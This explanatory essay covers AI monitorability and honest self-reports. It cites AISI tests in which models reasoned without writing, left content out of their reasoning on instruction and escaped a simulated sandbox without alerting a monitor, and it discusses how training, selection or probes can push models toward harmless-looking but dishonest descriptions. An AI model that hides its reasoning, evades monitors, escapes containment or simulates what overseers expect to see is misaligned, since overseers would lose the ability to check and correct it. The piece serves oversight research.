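A model can mislead an overseer more simply by leaving things out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests for this before companies release their models. A monitor, often a second AI model, reads what the first one does, what it writes as it reasons, or both. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change, and warned that the conditions it depends on could weaken. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are now weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

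*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. No model that AISI had tested before could solve problems estimated to take more than about six minutes. A model can therefore do a good deal of reasoning without writing any words for an overseer to read, whether or not they come from a shared vocabulary.

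AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still had trouble doing it over tens of thousands of words. A model could leave out an agreed word like "papered" in the same way. But these models were following an explicit instruction, and AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

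In a third test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to take part in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up at most about 16% of all runs. The newest model in the test, which AISI identified only by a code name, managed 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

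OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) found that models have difficulty controlling their written reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reported that this control can increase with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, and with training on text written by other models. It also reported that models that are better at predicting text in general tend to be better at reasoning without writing it down. The researchers consider control and unwritten reasoning imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

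*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

These results show that models can leave out information when told to and can sometimes get past a monitor. They don't show that any model has used a word it agreed on with an overseer against her. That remains a conjecture, though it has a plausible mechanism.

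### Keeping descriptions out of the reward

The simplest defence is to ignore a model's descriptions when deciding its rewards. In the example of the faulty software, removing the half-point penalty makes silence worth no more than an honest report. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns more broadly that readable reasoning may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how each training decision could affect it.

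This defence has gaps. The same network writes both the reasoning and the final answer, so training on answers can change how the model reasons in writing. OpenAI's results suggest that reinforcement learning can give a model more control over its reasoning, and the model could later use that control for other purposes. People can also reintroduce the pressure when they choose which model to release. If a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one whose descriptions cause the least concern, it has selected for harmless-looking descriptions, even though they weren't part of the reward.

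The hardest problem is that an overseer might need to train on internal evidence to get honest reports at all. The second theorem applies to training in which behaviour doesn't distinguish an honest model from a simulator. Friedl and colleagues therefore suggest that future work could use interpretability methods to provide feedback. For example, a probe could reward the model for saying "papered" when its activations indicate papering. But then the probe is part of the reward, and training may change the activations until the probe no longer detects anything. An overseer who does this should keep at least one other instrument out of training and use it only for tests.

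*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another way to change the training. The model learns from evaluators labeled by quality, and in use it receives the label for an ideal evaluator. This could help if the model learns what makes some evaluators better than others. But no evaluator in the training data is ideal, so the model might answer as if for someone only slightly more careful than the best one it had seen.

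### Comparing several readers

An overseer can compare a model's own report with a probe, a verbalizer and a second verbalizer from another team. Suppose two of these each miss 20 of 100 papered repairs. If their mistakes are unrelated, about four repairs will get past both. If both learned from the same overseer's verdicts, they may miss the same 20, and their agreement will make her more confident without good reason.

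Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that adding cameras to the vault would help, but that a capable enough system might find actions that fool all of them. They would rather not depend on people continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI. They also consider checking whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, but a human simulator could learn to pass those checks too, perhaps more easily than a model could learn to translate honestly. They call this last argument far from watertight.

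ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal to reward answers that vary more. The camera shows a diamond whether or not somebody has stolen it, so a simulator's answer is always that the diamond is there, while an honest model's answer is sometimes that it is gone. ARC's counterexample is a model that picks at random among the stories that fit the picture, so its answers vary but don't depend on where the diamond is.

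Tools for reading a model's internal states are most useful when they rely on different kinds of evidence. When a verbalizer's descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 kept mentioning Russian before the model switched language, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the word "vodka" in the user's message had caused the switch by replacing it with "champagne". Claude still answered in Russian. The test didn't use the verbalizer's descriptions, so a fault in the verbalizer couldn't have affected the result.

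### Changing the named state

When an overseer can't judge a model's answer herself, she can use an intervention to test whether the model is honestly reporting its own state or simulating what she would conclude. Suppose she has found an internal pattern that stands for papering, and she adds it to the activations while the model describes a long repair that is sound. The model's label for the repair should change to "papered" if it is reporting its own state, but stay "sound" if it is simulating her conclusion, because the text she would read hasn't changed. The test may be less informative on short repairs, because the model could also use the pattern to predict what she would notice.

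She needs the right pattern for this test. If she found it with the 1,000 short repairs, she would have noticed the fault in every case where it remained. Her probe may therefore have learned to detect whether she would notice a fault, and then it would fail on long repairs in the same way as the model's reports.

Models that researchers built to test this provide some encouraging evidence. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models that answered truthfully when the prompt mentioned one character, Alice, and made systematic mistakes when it mentioned another, Bob. Probes usually recovered the right answer even while the model was giving Bob's, so the models still represented the truth in those cases. However, these models had learned their mistakes from brief extra training, and a model that had simulated its evaluators throughout its training might represent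 the truth in a form that is harder to recover.

Interventions can also fail when the word is correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their edits to Claude's planned rhyme often failed. They suggest that the plan may have its main effect at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the rebuilt activation may have been imperfect. An overseer whose test fails should therefore try other layers and positions before concluding that the model has been using the word to mislead her.
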